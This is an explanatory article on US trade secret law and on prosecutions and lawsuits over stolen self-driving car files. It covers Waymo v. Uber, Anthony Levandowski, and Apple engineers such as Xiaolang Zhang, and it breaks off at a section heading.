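# AI trade secret theft prosecutions before 2022: Waymo v. Uber, Levandowski and the Apple car engineers

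## Trade secret law and what a self-driving project keeps secret

Insider theft of trade secrets is the copying of a company's confidential information by people whom the company had itself given access to it. Companies and federal prosecutors in the United States accused several engineers of doing this between 2015 and 2019 at the self-driving car projects of Google and Apple. Their cases were among the first over AI-related technology. They also came before large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text) made the theft of a trained model a prominent worry. What happened, then, when people with authorised access took this kind of technology from its developer? The main cases are these:

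- 2017 to 2018: *Waymo v. Uber*, a civil suit. Waymo, which had begun as Google's self-driving project, sued Uber over some 14,000 files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded before he left. The companies settled during the trial.
- From 2018: the prosecutions of three engineers from Apple's car project. Prosecutors charged Xiaolang Zhang in July 2018, Jizhong Chen in January 2019 and Weibao Wang, whom they accused of taking source code, in 2023. Zhang pleaded guilty in 2022.
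- 2019 to 2021: *United States v. Levandowski*, the criminal case over the Google files. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts and later received a presidential pardon.

### What counts as a trade secret

Civil and criminal cases share one federal definition, in § 1839(3) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Almost any technical or business information can qualify, program code and prototypes included, in whatever form someone stores it. The federal appeals court for California and other western states publishes model instructions for juries, and one of them, the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, splits the definition into three elements:

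1. The information is actually secret. Other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, such as taking apart a product they have bought.
2. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. The information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

Until 2016, information counted as secret under the statute if "the public" didn't know it. Read literally, that protected information every specialist in an industry knew, as long as laypeople didn't. Congress then replaced "the public" with people who could profit from the information, to match the wording of state law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). For a self-driving car project, secrecy therefore depends on what engineers at rival firms know.

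Engineers who change jobs can lawfully take a good deal of knowledge with them. The Ninth Circuit excludes the skills and abilities that employees develop at work from trade secret protection, though specific facts can stay secret even if an employee has only memorised them. Waymo's suit shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. The company listed 121 trade secrets, many about lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings by timing reflected laser pulses. The first entry claimed a general way of arranging light sources on a circuit board. In a May 2017 order in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2017), Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California called this "Optics 101" and refused to treat it as a secret. He thought another entry would likely qualify after Waymo narrowed it to one specific choice in the placement of laser diodes, which its engineers said they had reached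 through months of trial and error.

Even a specific design can be partly public. In November 2017 the Northern District of California left a jury to decide whether one of Waymo's lens designs was generally known. A Waymo patent had already disclosed substantial parts of the design, and the lidar maker Velodyne used the same type of lens, although Waymo said it did so for a different purpose.

Reasonable measures are easier to show. Courts have accepted confidentiality agreements, locked rooms and need-to-know access. An owner does not have to hide a secret from the staff who work with it, so the law can protect files that a whole engineering team can open. Engineers on Project Chauffeur, Google's self-driving effort, kept their hardware designs on a password-protected server, the SVN repository. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Anthony Scott Levandowski*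 (2019), employees had to email the administrator for a username and password. Levandowski had also signed employment agreements with a confidentiality clause. In the civil case, Uber did not dispute that Waymo's efforts were reasonable.

### The two federal crimes

Until 1996 the federal government left trade secret law to the states, according to *Protecting Trade Secrets* (2020) by the law firm Troutman. In October 1996 Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act, which created two crimes.

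Theft of trade secrets, § 1832 of Title 18, is the commercial offence. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Theft of Trade Secrets*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied, downloaded or received the information without authorisation. They must also prove that the defendant intended to use it for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and either intended to injure the owner or knew that injury would follow. The secret must relate to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce. Congress adopted this commerce requirement in 2012, after an appeals court had limited the crime to secrets about products that were on the market or being prepared for it. The wider wording covers the internal tools of a company that intends to run its cars as a service rather than sell them.

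Most of this concerns the defendant's state of mind. The thief can be the intended beneficiary, and no actual profit or harm is required, so prosecutors can charge an engineer who never opened the files at a new job. But someone who copies files without intending economic gain for anyone has not committed this crime, even if the copying broke company rules.

The Justice Department holds that all a defendant must have known about the information itself is that it was proprietary, meaning that it belonged to someone else with an exclusive right to it. The Congressional Research Service found that courts have not always agreed, and cites a federal court in Illinois that required knowledge of "the general attributes of a trade secret". The disagreement probably matters less for an engineer who signed a confidentiality agreement and needed a special login to reach the files.

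Charges of attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalties as theft itself. In such cases, the Ninth Circuit does not require prosecutors to make the hardest technical argument, that the files contained a trade secret, provided that the defendant reasonably believed they did. Prosecutors charged Levandowski with both theft and attempted theft in every count.

To prove economic espionage under § 1831, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, one of its agents, or a body that the government substantially owns, controls or directs. Benefit to a private foreign company without such a tie is not enough. The benefit may be strategic or reputational as well as economic, and prosecutors do not have to prove intent to injure the owner. They charged the Google and Apple car engineers only under § 1832.

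*When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide* (Law360, 2025) says that prosecutions for either crime used to be rare. The U.S. Department of Justice does not want its prosecutors to treat every theft as a criminal matter. *Economic Espionage*, a chapter of its manual, directs them to weigh the scope of the crime and any foreign government's part in it, the economic injury, the type of secret, the deterrent value of a prosecution, and whether a civil suit would be an effective remedy. The chapter adds that the availability of a civil suit should not be the only factor, since victims can almost always bring one.

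### Suing and prosecuting

State law already allowed owners to sue, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added a federal claim in § 1836. The claim is for misappropriation, which means acquiring a trade secret when one knows or has reason to know that it was obtained by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent. The U.S. Code limits the claim to misappropriation in which at least one act took place on or after 11 May 2016. Levandowski had finished his downloads in January 2016, so Waymo's federal claim needed a later act, such as the use of its designs at Uber, which bought Levandowski's company that August.

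In a prosecution the government must prove each element beyond a reasonable doubt, but a civil plaintiff has to persuade the jury only that the claim is "more probably true than not true", in the words of the Ninth Circuit's *Burden of Proof*. Even a plaintiff with strong evidence can lose a verdict if the jury is told the wrong side bears that burden. Three senior engineers left Comet, which makes components for chip-making equipment, and took thousands of confidential documents to its rival XP Power, where they delivered complete designs for new products in nine days. A jury awarded Comet $40 million. The Ninth Circuit's *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026) reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly told jurors that XP had to prove the secrets were readily ascertainable. Under the federal act the plaintiff must prove that they were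 not, whereas California law puts the burden on the defendant. One of the three appeal judges dissented and would have upheld the verdict because the evidence was so strong.

A plaintiff who wins can obtain an injunction and either damages for its own loss and the other side's unjust gain or a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may also award attorney's fees and additional damages of up to twice the original amount. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order the seizure of property before the accused party has heard of the suit. An injunction under the act cannot stop a person from taking a new job, and any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows. A criminal conviction brings prison or a fine, compulsory restitution to the victim and possibly forfeiture of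 property. The recommended sentence depends largely on the estimated loss.

| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) | Federal civil claim (§ 1836) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | Federal prosecutors | Federal prosecutors, with approval from the head of the National Security Division | The owner of the secret |
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt | More probable than not |
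| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years | None |
| Maximum fine for a person | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if higher | $5 million, or twice the gain or loss if higher | None; damages instead |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | The highest of $5 million, three times the secret's value, or twice the gain or loss | The highest of $10 million, three times the secret's value, or twice the gain or loss | None; damages instead |

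The choice of defendant can matter as much as the standard of proof. Waymo sued Uber and two companies that Levandowski had founded, but not Levandowski. It therefore had to show that each company had itself acquired, used or disclosed Waymo's secrets, and the Northern District of California refused to accept his taking of the files as a substitute for that proof. The prosecutors who later charged Levandowski himself did not have to show that any Google design had ended up in an Uber product.

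### What a self-driving project holds

A self-driving car has to sense the road, identify what is on it and decide how to drive. Lidar does much of the sensing. A lidar unit, usually mounted on the outside of the car, fires pulses from an array of lasers and uses the reflections to determine the distance, size and shape of nearby objects. Engineers use lidar beforehand to build a three-dimensional map of the fixed surroundings, and the car uses it while driving to detect other vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles. Project Chauffeur spent years and millions of dollars on its own lidar. The U.S. Department of Justice said that in 2015 and 2016 this custom equipment was a key difference between Google and its competitors.

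The sensor designs specify where the lasers, lenses and detectors go, and the circuit schematics describe the electronics that fire the lasers and read the returns. Both cover hardware that is separate from the AI, and the same lidar would work in a surveying instrument with no machine learning.

Driving software turns sensor readings into steering and braking. Engineers write part of it as ordinary code. Other parts run models that have learned from examples to do things like recognise a cyclist or predict where a pedestrian will walk. These models and the code that trains them are AI in the strict sense. The models are trained on sensor logs from test drives, in which people have often marked each object individually. A rival who obtained the logs would still have to train a model on them.

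Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. After training, they sit in files that anyone with access can copy. Someone who has the weights and the fairly short code that describes the model's structure can run the model without the original data or the cost of training. A rival with a stolen schematic still has to manufacture a board and test it. Stolen weights probably save a rival less work for a self-driving car than for a language model, because a model that learned from one company's sensors may do badly with another's. Weights that a company keeps confidential seem to fit the definition of a trade secret in § 1839 as easily as source code does, but a company that publishes its weights gives up that protection.

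Projects also keep records of what failed. A note that a promising design overheats, or that a training method stalls, can save a competitor months, even though no one would sell what it describes. Because the statute covers potential as well as actual value, such records can be trade secrets too.

The files in the Levandowski indictment come from a narrow part of this range. Each of the 33 counts concerns one file. Prosecutors traced 26 to the SVN repository, and all of those concern lidar hardware: board layouts, receiver and laser circuits, motor designs, and a set of "simulation models", which simulate a circuit and are unrelated to machine learning. The other seven came from Google Drive. Two are engineering presentations, four are instructions for calibrating, tuning or testing lidar, and one tracks the project's progress and plans in late 2015. No count concerns driving software, recorded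 data or model weights. The allegation that Wang took source code from Apple comes closer to AI in the strict sense.

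## Waymo v. Uber, 2015 to 2018

Waymo could show almost hour by hour how Levandowski copied Google's files. It had much more trouble showing that Uber had built anything from them, and the companies settled before a jury could decide. The fullest account of the downloads is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff’s Motion* (2017). Judge Alsup issued it on 11 May, after Waymo asked for a preliminary injunction, which restrains a party until trial. He had only the evidence the two sides had gathered in a few hurried weeks, but he expected Waymo to prove most of the facts below at trial without contradiction.

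### The downloads and the sale of Otto

In the summer of 2015 Levandowski, a star engineer on Project Chauffeur, told his colleague Pierre-Yves Droz that it would be nice to start a new self-driving company. He said Uber would be interested in buying the team behind Google's lidar, and he had talked with Brian McClendon, an executive on Uber's self-driving project. Over the autumn his talks with Uber moved from selling it kits for converting cars to selling it his planned start-up.

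On 3 December Levandowski searched Google's intranet for how to log in to the SVN repository. The server encrypted its traffic, admitted only users on a regularly audited list, and required a special program. He installed that program on his work laptop on 11 December and downloaded over 14,000 files totaling 9.7 gigabytes, including 2 gigabytes from lidar folders. On 14 December he attached a portable data transfer device to the laptop for about eight hours. Four days later he installed a new operating system, which wiped the machine. In January he exported six more documents about the project and its lidar from Google Drive to a personal device. He used his own credentials throughout.

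On 5 January 2016 Levandowski told Droz that he planned to "replicate" Google's lidar at his new company. A week later Uber executives were drafting a list of milestones for the new company, which they planned to discuss with him. One of them, John Bares, wrote that the milestones were demanding, but that Levandowski was also asking for a lot of money. Levandowski founded Ottomotto on 15 January, resigned from Google without notice on 27 January, and founded a sister company, Otto Trucking, on 1 February. By 29 January people at Uber were exchanging emails that Uber later said were written "in anticipation of litigation" over the purchase of Ottomotto.

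Uber bought the two companies, together known as Otto, in August 2016 for about $680 million. It put Levandowski in charge of its self-driving work, and he reported to the chief executive, Travis Kalanick.

### The Stroz report

In March 2016, before the purchase, lawyers for Uber and Ottomotto hired the forensics firm Stroz Friedberg to investigate whether Levandowski and four colleagues had kept confidential Google information or broken their duties to Google while recruiting for the new company. Its investigators interviewed all five people, copied 53 devices and online accounts, and processed more than 1.5 million files. The firm completed its *Summary Report Project Unicorn Investigation* (2016), usually called the Stroz report, on 5 August.

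Levandowski told them that he had recently found five discs in a storage unit in a closet at home. The discs held source code, design files, laser files and engineering documents from Google's cars. He had mentioned the discs at a meeting with Uber on 11 March. By his account, the Uber executive Cameron Poetzscher told him to preserve them, while Kalanick wanted nothing to do with them and told him to "do what he needed to do". Levandowski said he then took the discs to a shredding company in Oakland, watched the staff destroy them, and paid in cash without getting a receipt. His co-founder, Lior Ron, gave a slightly different account, in which another Uber executive phoned after the meeting to advise against destroying the discs, but they were already gone.

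The investigators went to the shredding company in April. Nobody there recognised Levandowski from a photograph, and the manager found no receipt with his signature. She did find one from 14 March, three days after the meeting, showing that a customer had paid cash to have five discs destroyed. The signature was illegible, and the firm had no way to connect the receipt to him. The evidence that he destroyed the discs is therefore mostly his own account.

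It is also unclear whether the discs had anything to do with the December download. Levandowski said he had last opened the material on them between November 2014 and January 2015, which would rule out a connection. But Stroz Friedberg found signs that the storage unit served as a backup for his personal MacBook, which had last connected to it on 8 March 2016. The MacBook's system logs for 14 December 2015, the day he attached the transfer device to his work laptop, listed about 24,000 files in a desktop folder named "chauffeur-svn", then about 24,000 in a folder of the same name in the trash. The name and date suggest that files from the SVN repository had reached his own computer. However, the number of files doesn't match the download, and the firm identified the deleted files by their names.

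Levandowski had also kept other Google material. He first told Stroz Friedberg's investigators that he did not sync his work email with his personal laptop, then looked and appeared surprised to find that he had done so in 2014. The laptop held about 50,000 Google messages. The firm found it "difficult to believe" that he had not known how much data he had. On 24 February 2016, about four weeks after he left Google, he had opened a spreadsheet of weekly updates on Project Chauffeur. On 9 March he told Ron to delete all their messages from his computer and phone that night. During his interview at Stroz Friedberg's office on 22 March, he tried to empty the trash on his laptop, though the trash turned out to be empty.

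Stroz Friedberg accepted that many of the deletions may have been honest attempts to get rid of confidential files, as someone who leaves a company is supposed to do. But it thought that by March, when Levandowski knew an investigation was coming, he should have left the material alone.

The question that mattered most to Uber was whether Levandowski had passed Google's data to Ottomotto or anyone else, and the firm "discovered no evidence" that he had. This is some evidence that he had not, because the investigators had his devices and were looking for transfers. But the search was limited. With the consent of Uber, Ottomotto and the five employees, the firm did not read every document it had marked as potentially relevant. It could not tell whether the source code it had collected was Google's. It also finished in the month Uber completed the purchase, so it could not cover anything Levandowski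 did once he was running Uber's project.

The investigation is also strong evidence that Uber knew of the risk. Uber's executives heard about the discs on 11 March. Its outside lawyers asked for interim findings, including a redacted record of Levandowski's interview, before Uber signed the agreement to buy Ottomotto on 11 April.

### How Google found the downloads

So many employees left for Otto in quick succession in the summer of 2016 that Google became suspicious and began to look into how they had left. Around October, Gary Brown, a Google security engineer, discovered Levandowski's downloads, about ten months after they took place. Brown also found that two employees who joined Otto in late July had exported documents from Google Drive shortly before. Sameer Kshirsagar, a manager who negotiated with lidar suppliers, had exported five, and Radu Raduta, a manufacturing engineer, had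 exported three. Kshirsagar later swore that he had needed the documents for his job at Google and had taken no copies with him.

Such logs show which files left Google's systems, but not what happened to them afterwards. Waymo got its first evidence of that by accident. On 13 December 2016, Gorilla Circuits, which supplied Waymo with lidar components, mistakenly sent a Waymo employee an email with the subject line "OTTO FILES". The email included drawings of a circuit board for Uber that, in Waymo's view, closely resembled the board in its own current lidar.

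In February 2017 Waymo asked authorities in Nevada for their public records on Otto and obtained a document in which Otto described a custom lidar with 64 lasers, built in-house. Waymo sued on 23 February. Three weeks later Uber told the Nevada authorities in writing that any lidar on the vehicles in question had been a commercially available model. Waymo argued that the document referred to Spider, a lidar that Otto had been designing and that Uber abandoned in October 2016, and Uber did not contest this.

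Uber complained that Waymo could have sued in October, as soon as it knew of the downloads. Uber also argued that Waymo still had no evidence that anyone had used the files. Alsup thought the second argument defeated the first, since a company can reasonably wait to sue until it has some sign of use.

### Levandowski's silence and Uber's defence

Levandowski, who knew the most about the files, refused to talk about them. At a closed hearing on 29 March 2017, his lawyers invoked his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. He then refused nearly all of Waymo's questions and requests for documents. He faced no criminal charges at the time, but the right also protects a witness in a civil case who has reason to fear prosecution.

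A civil court can sometimes infer from such a refusal to answer that the answer would have been damaging. Waymo asked Alsup to infer that Levandowski still had the files, that he had brought them to Uber on his own devices, that he had consulted them while working from home, and that Uber had used the secrets in its lidar. Its lawyers argued that Uber would otherwise benefit from his silence. Alsup declined for the time being. He thought the evidence that Levandowski had kept the files was overwhelming without any inference. Whether Uber had used the secrets was the main question in the case, and he would not use an inference to make up for missing evidence when Waymo had insisted on an early hearing despite his warning that the evidence would be incomplete.

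Uber did not deny that Levandowski had taken the files, but said they had never reached the company. It had searched its servers for terms connected with the 14,000 files and found none of them, and it maintained that its engineers had developed its lidar independently. In June 2017, according to Fortune's *Uber Says It Never Told Levandowski to Take Waymo's Files* (2017), Uber said it believed he had downloaded them to secure a $120 million bonus he expected from his old employer, and that the downloads had nothing to do with his next job. It did not explain how having the files would have helped him get the bonus. Uber also cited the five discs in its defence, because Kalanick had told Levandowski "emphatically" that Uber did not want what was on them. Waymo replied that the same conversation proved Uber's executives knew before hiring him that he had Google material.

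Alsup found the searches unpersuasive because Levandowski could have kept the files on his own devices and consulted them whenever he liked. Uber's lawyers admitted that nothing had prevented him. Uber's account of how it had developed its lidar left out Levandowski's work, although Uber had paid a great deal to put him in charge. Otto and Uber had each made Kshirsagar agree in his offer letter not to bring or use other companies' confidential information. Uber produced no such letter for Levandowski, and it could find no document showing that it had kept him away from its lidar designs.

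### What the judge granted and refused

Alsup found "compelling" evidence that Levandowski had taken the files and probably still had them. He also found that Uber knew or should have known this when it hired him.

Waymo's evidence of use concerned mainly two features of Fuji, the lidar that Uber was then developing. First, Fuji used exactly the same specific choice in the placement of laser diodes that Alsup thought would likely qualify as a secret. An Uber engineer testified that the choice had little importance and was just "easy to type", which Alsup did not believe. Second, Fuji used a particular arrangement of diodes and circuit boards, which Uber had adapted to a different overall design. Uber called the arrangement an obvious solution but could not point to any publication or any other company's lidar that contained it.

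This was enough to raise "serious questions", a lower standard than likely success. A court may grant an injunction on that basis if refusing it would hurt the plaintiff far more than granting it would hurt the defendant. Alsup concluded that some information from the files, "if not the files themselves", had "seeped into" Uber's lidar work. This was the closest any judge or jury came to finding that Uber had used Waymo's designs. His conclusion was provisional, and he allowed that further evidence might show that the diode placement was not a secret.

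He was more critical of the rest of Waymo's case. He found that Waymo had traced few of its 121 asserted secrets into Uber's technology, had claimed general principles as its own, and had changed its descriptions when challenged. Its patent claims failed completely. Waymo's expert had relied on the misdirected drawings and the Nevada document to predict that Uber's Fuji lidar sent and received light through a single shared lens, as in Waymo's patents, but Waymo's later inspection showed that it did not.

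| Measure | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Uber from using any of the 121 asserted secrets | Refused | Some were not secrets, few had a traceable link to Uber's technology, and a ban would in effect have halted Uber's self-driving work until trial |
| Ban Uber from using the two matching features | Refused | The burden on Uber's lidar work was out of proportion to Waymo's limited evidence of use |
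| Act on the patent claims | Refused | Fuji did not have the patented lens design, and Uber had abandoned Spider before it became a working prototype |
| Make Uber do all it could to recover the files | Granted | Levandowski probably still had them and could consult them at any time |
| Keep Levandowski away from lidar | Granted | Uber had just taken him off lidar itself, so the order cost it little and gave Waymo considerable protection |

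The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California restricted Levandowski's work but let Uber continue developing its lidar. Judge Alsup acted before trial because he believed misuse of the files might be "virtually untraceable". Levandowski could look up a measurement at home and suggest it at work the next day without any file passing through an Uber server, and Uber could attribute the improvement to his talent.

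Uber had to use all its authority to have the files returned to Waymo or the court by 31 May. It also had to give a sworn account of everyone who had seen or heard any part of them. This time it had to interview people as well as search its servers. A further order required a log of every conversation in which Levandowski had mentioned lidar to anyone at Uber, Otto or their suppliers. Waymo's lawyers and one expert could inspect all of Uber's current lidar work, including source code and emails. In return, Waymo had to post security of $5 million.

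Alsup did not think the Fifth Amendment prevented Uber from pressuring Levandowski. The amendment restrains the government, so a private employer could threaten to fire him if he did not hand over the files. Uber had fired him by late June.

### The referral to prosecutors

In the one-paragraph *Order of Referral to United States Attorney*, issued the same day as the injunction, Alsup (2017) referred the case to federal prosecutors to investigate possible trade secret theft. He took no position on whether a prosecution was warranted and left that decision to them. Lawyers and law professors quoted in Fox Business' *Uber's Driverless Cars Are Clouded by Possible Federal Probe* knew of little or no precedent for such a referral in a civil trade secrets case.

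The referral must have made Levandowski even less likely to testify for either side, because the prosecution he had feared was now a real possibility. Prosecutors charged him in August 2019.

### The fight over the Stroz report

Waymo first learned of the Stroz report at the closed hearing in March 2017, when Uber's lawyers mentioned that a third party had examined Levandowski before the purchase and said that they would withhold the report as privileged. Levandowski tried and failed to stop Uber from revealing even who had written it. Waymo then asked for the report itself, and Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Corley, who handled disputes over evidence in the case, ordered Uber to produce it. On 21 June, Alsup upheld her decision in the *Order Denying Motions for Relief from Judge Corley’s Nondispositive Pretrial Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

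Uber and Levandowski relied on two protections. One was attorney-client privilege, which covers what clients tell their lawyers in confidence to get legal advice. The lawyers who had hired Stroz Friedberg represented Uber and Ottomotto, and Levandowski had his own lawyer. Corley found that Levandowski had sat for the interview because the terms of the sale required it, not to get advice from Ottomotto's lawyers, so the interview was never privileged. Uber argued that everyone involved had a common interest in defending against a suit from Waymo. But a common interest only allows people to share information that is already privileged without losing the privilege.

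The second protection, for work product, covers documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. A party loses it by showing the document to an adversary. Corley held that Uber had done this when it shared the contents with Ottomotto, Levandowski and Ron. They were about to become Uber's partners, but Uber was investigating them at the time, and the results could have hurt them. Uber's best evidence of a joint legal defence was a letter engaging Stroz Friedberg, dated "as of" 4 March 2016. Corley found that the parties had most likely revised the letter on 11 April, the day they signed the purchase agreement, so it was poor evidence of what they intended in March.

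This ruling shows that a company that investigates a new hire or an acquisition may have to give the findings to an opponent in court. Uber had commissioned its investigation partly to protect itself, but it had to give Waymo a detailed record of what its new head of self-driving had kept and deleted.

Levandowski, this time without Uber, asked the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, to overturn the Northern District of California's ruling. The appeals court refused on 13 September. The same day, it rejected Uber's attempt to move the trade secret claims from open court into private arbitration under a clause in Levandowski's employment agreements with Google. According to the law firm Wiley's *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin* (2017), the court held that Waymo's allegations of collusion with Uber were not closely enough connected to the obligations in those agreements. Waymo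 pursued Levandowski in a separate arbitration over the poaching of its staff.

The Stroz report became public on 2 October 2017, and each company found support in it. In a statement quoted in Axios' *The due diligence report at center of Waymo-Uber case*, Waymo said that Uber had known about a "massive trove" of Google material and bought Levandowski's company anyway, and that Levandowski had secretly photographed thousands of screens of confidential files with his phone. Uber answered that it had hired the investigators to keep Google's property out, and that Waymo had found nothing in 60 hours of inspecting Uber's premises, code and computers. The two statements hardly conflict, because Waymo was describing what Levandowski had and Uber was describing what was on its own premises.

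Waymo said the material from Levandowski's devices amounted to 1.4 million documents and 176,000 source code files, according to Gizmodo's *The Due Diligence Report on Otto and Anthony Levandowski Is Finally Public*. The code figure was misleading, because Stroz Friedberg had collected 174,311 of those files from another Otto employee, Soren Juelsgaard, and only about 734 from Levandowski. When the due diligence report was released, Waymo had reviewed about a fifth of the documents and was asking to postpone the trial, which Alsup had set for 10 October.

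### Trial and settlement

The trial opened in San Francisco on 5 February 2018. By then Waymo had cut its list of 121 secrets to eight, all concerning hardware. Shortly before the trial, Alsup had rejected a proposed instruction inviting the jury to draw adverse inferences against Uber, calling it argumentative and unusable. Kalanick testified during the first week. The companies announced a settlement on the morning of the fifth day, before the hearing resumed.

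Korosec (2018) reported the settlement terms in *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet’s Waymo Unit*. Uber transferred 0.34% of its equity to Waymo, worth about $245 million at the $72 billion valuation from its latest funding round. Uber also agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. Software was an unexpected inclusion because the suit had been about hardware. The companies also agreed to hire an independent expert to check Uber's software.

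Uber admitted very little. In *Uber and Waymo Reach Settlement*, Dara Khosrowshahi (2018), who had replaced Kalanick as chief executive, expressed regret and wrote that Uber should have handled the purchase of Otto differently. He denied that any trade secrets had reached Uber or that Uber had used any of Waymo's proprietary information. About the files, he said only that some Waymo employees might have taken them when they left. Eighteen months later, after the indictment, he was more direct, saying it "sure looked like" Levandowski had taken information from Google, as Newcomer and Chang (2019) reported in *Uber CEO Says It ‘Sure Looked Like’ Levandowski Took Google’s Files*.

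*Uber's Waymo Settlement Seen as a Win for New CEO* (Morris, 2018) reports that people in the industry regarded the settlement as close to the best result Uber could have hoped for. The $245 million payment is weak evidence of whether Uber used Waymo's designs. A company may pay that much because it expects to lose, or because it wants to end a damaging trial and get back to work. Waymo gave up the chance of a verdict that Uber had copied its lidar. The jury never decided whether the eight designs were secrets or whether Uber had used them.

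### The software review

In November 2019 Uber disclosed to investors that the independent expert had made final "adverse findings" about certain functions in its self-driving software. Uber expected to pay a licence fee or redesign the software, which could delay its self-driving vehicles, according to the filing quoted in Silicon UK's *Uber Still Using Waymo Technology*. Waymo said the findings further confirmed its allegation that Uber had misappropriated Waymo's software.

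The expert's findings are the strongest evidence that Uber was using some of Waymo's technology, because both companies had hired the expert. But the expert was applying a private agreement, not deciding a lawsuit, and Uber declined to give any details beyond its filing. The findings also concerned self-driving software rather than lidar. Engadget's *Uber may have to pay Waymo or redesign its self-driving software* (2019) initially linked them to the criminal charges against Levandowski, but was corrected because those charges did not involve the software under review. The findings therefore do not show whether the lidar files he downloaded in December 2015 influenced an Uber product.

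Uber chose to redesign its software. In early 2020 it told investors that the expert had approved the revised version as free of Waymo's trade secrets, which ended the review.

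## The Apple engineers charged over car project files

Google took about ten months to find Levandowski's downloads, while Apple began checking the activity of its engineer Xiaolang Zhang the day after he resigned, and the FBI arrested him within ten weeks. Zhang is the only one of the three Apple engineers with a known conviction. Jizhong Chen pleaded not guilty, and Weibao Wang flew to China almost five years before prosecutors charged him. The accounts of what Chen and Wang did are allegations by prosecutors and the FBI.

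### Who could open Apple's files

Apple hid its car project, known as Titan, from most of its staff. FBI agent Eric Proudfoot (2018) described the rules under oath in the *Criminal Complaint* against Zhang. An employee needed "disclosure", Apple's word for permission to receive information about a project. Someone who already had disclosure had to sponsor the request and give a business reason, and an administrator then approved or refused it. About 5,000 of Apple's more than 135,000 full-time employees had disclosure for the car.

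To open the project's confidential databases, disclosed employees also had to be logged in to Apple's private network and make a separate request, unless Apple had designated them "core" to the project. About 2,700 people could open at least one of the databases. By January 2019, when prosecutors charged Chen, the FBI was also describing limits on the building where the project was based. Only 1,200 core employees could enter it, according to Business Insider, and Apple did not list the project among the building's uses, even internally.

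New staff signed an agreement not to transfer Apple's intellectual property without its consent, and they took a yearly course on handling confidential material. Anyone cleared to know about the car project also attended a secrecy training session in person. Apple taught them that even their families should not know about the project, and that they must not store Apple's property on devices outside their personal control.

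These precautions should make it easy for prosecutors to show that Apple took reasonable measures to keep its secrets. They did less to stop an engineer who had passed every check from copying the files he had access to. Apple logged activity on its databases, but in the Zhang and Wang cases it examined the logs only after the engineer had resigned.

### Xiaolang Zhang

Zhang joined Apple in December 2015 as a hardware engineer. By 2018 he was designing and testing circuit boards that analysed data from the car's sensors. He was a core employee with broad access to the databases.

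Zhang took paternity leave from 1 to 28 April 2018 and travelled to China with his family. On 30 April he told his supervisor that he was resigning to move back to China because his mother was in poor health. Later in the meeting, he said he intended to work for Xpeng, a Guangzhou electric car company that was developing self-driving technology and also did business as XMotors. The supervisor found him evasive and called in Apple's product security team. Zhang handed over two iPhones and a laptop, and Apple cut off his access and had him escorted off campus.

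The next day Apple began going through his records. One database recorded 581 rows of activity by Zhang on 28 April, compared with 610 in the whole previous month. Another, which held technical documents for the project, recorded 3,390 rows over 28 and 29 April, compared with 1,484 between July 2017 and March 2018. The documents he downloaded that weekend included requirements for the prototypes' power supply, battery system and suspension mounts. Proudfoot counted rows of logged activity, not files, so the figures show a sudden increase in activity but not how much Zhang kept.

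Badge records and security cameras also showed him on campus at about 9:14 p.m. on Saturday 28 April. He went into the software and hardware labs and left within an hour, carrying a computer keyboard, cables and a large box.

When Apple interviewed him again on 2 May, Zhang at first denied being on campus during his leave or removing any Apple property. He changed his account once the interviewers told him they knew about the Saturday visit. He admitted taking data from the databases and sending it to his wife's laptop by AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-sharing feature. He also admitted taking two circuit boards and a Linux server from the hardware lab. He said he had removed this hardware before his leave began, which would mean it was not in the large box.

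Zhang left the interview and came back in less than an hour with the laptop, the server and the boards. The laptop had a folder of about 40 gigabytes, and its logs recorded AirDrop activity on 29 and 30 April. Apple's forensic team later told the FBI that roughly 60 percent of the data on the machine was "highly problematic".

Prosecutors based the charge on a single file from this material, a 25-page document with electrical schematics for one of the project's circuit boards. They probably chose it because its secrecy was easy to prove. Only employees with disclosure could open it, and the drawing carried a notice that its contents were Apple's property and must not be copied, so Zhang could hardly argue that he had thought the information was public.

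Zhang's intent was harder to establish because he had given Apple innocent explanations. He said he thought the hardware might help him in another job at Apple, where he had been negotiating a transfer before his leave. He said he had downloaded the data because he was interested in "platforms" and wanted to study it on his own. When FBI agents searched his home on 27 June, he told them he had moved the files to his wife's laptop because he had to return his own and wanted to keep access to them. This helped the prosecution, since he knew when he copied the files that he was going to work for a competitor. But he denied having passed the data on from the laptop, and Proudfoot's affidavit describes no transfer to Xpeng.

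After Zhang pleaded guilty, Xpeng said it had no dispute with Apple and "no correlation with this case", according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Apple Engineer Pleads Guilty in Trade Secrets Theft Case* (2022). The company also said it was not involved in any further investigation by US law enforcement.

### Zhang's arrest, plea and sentence

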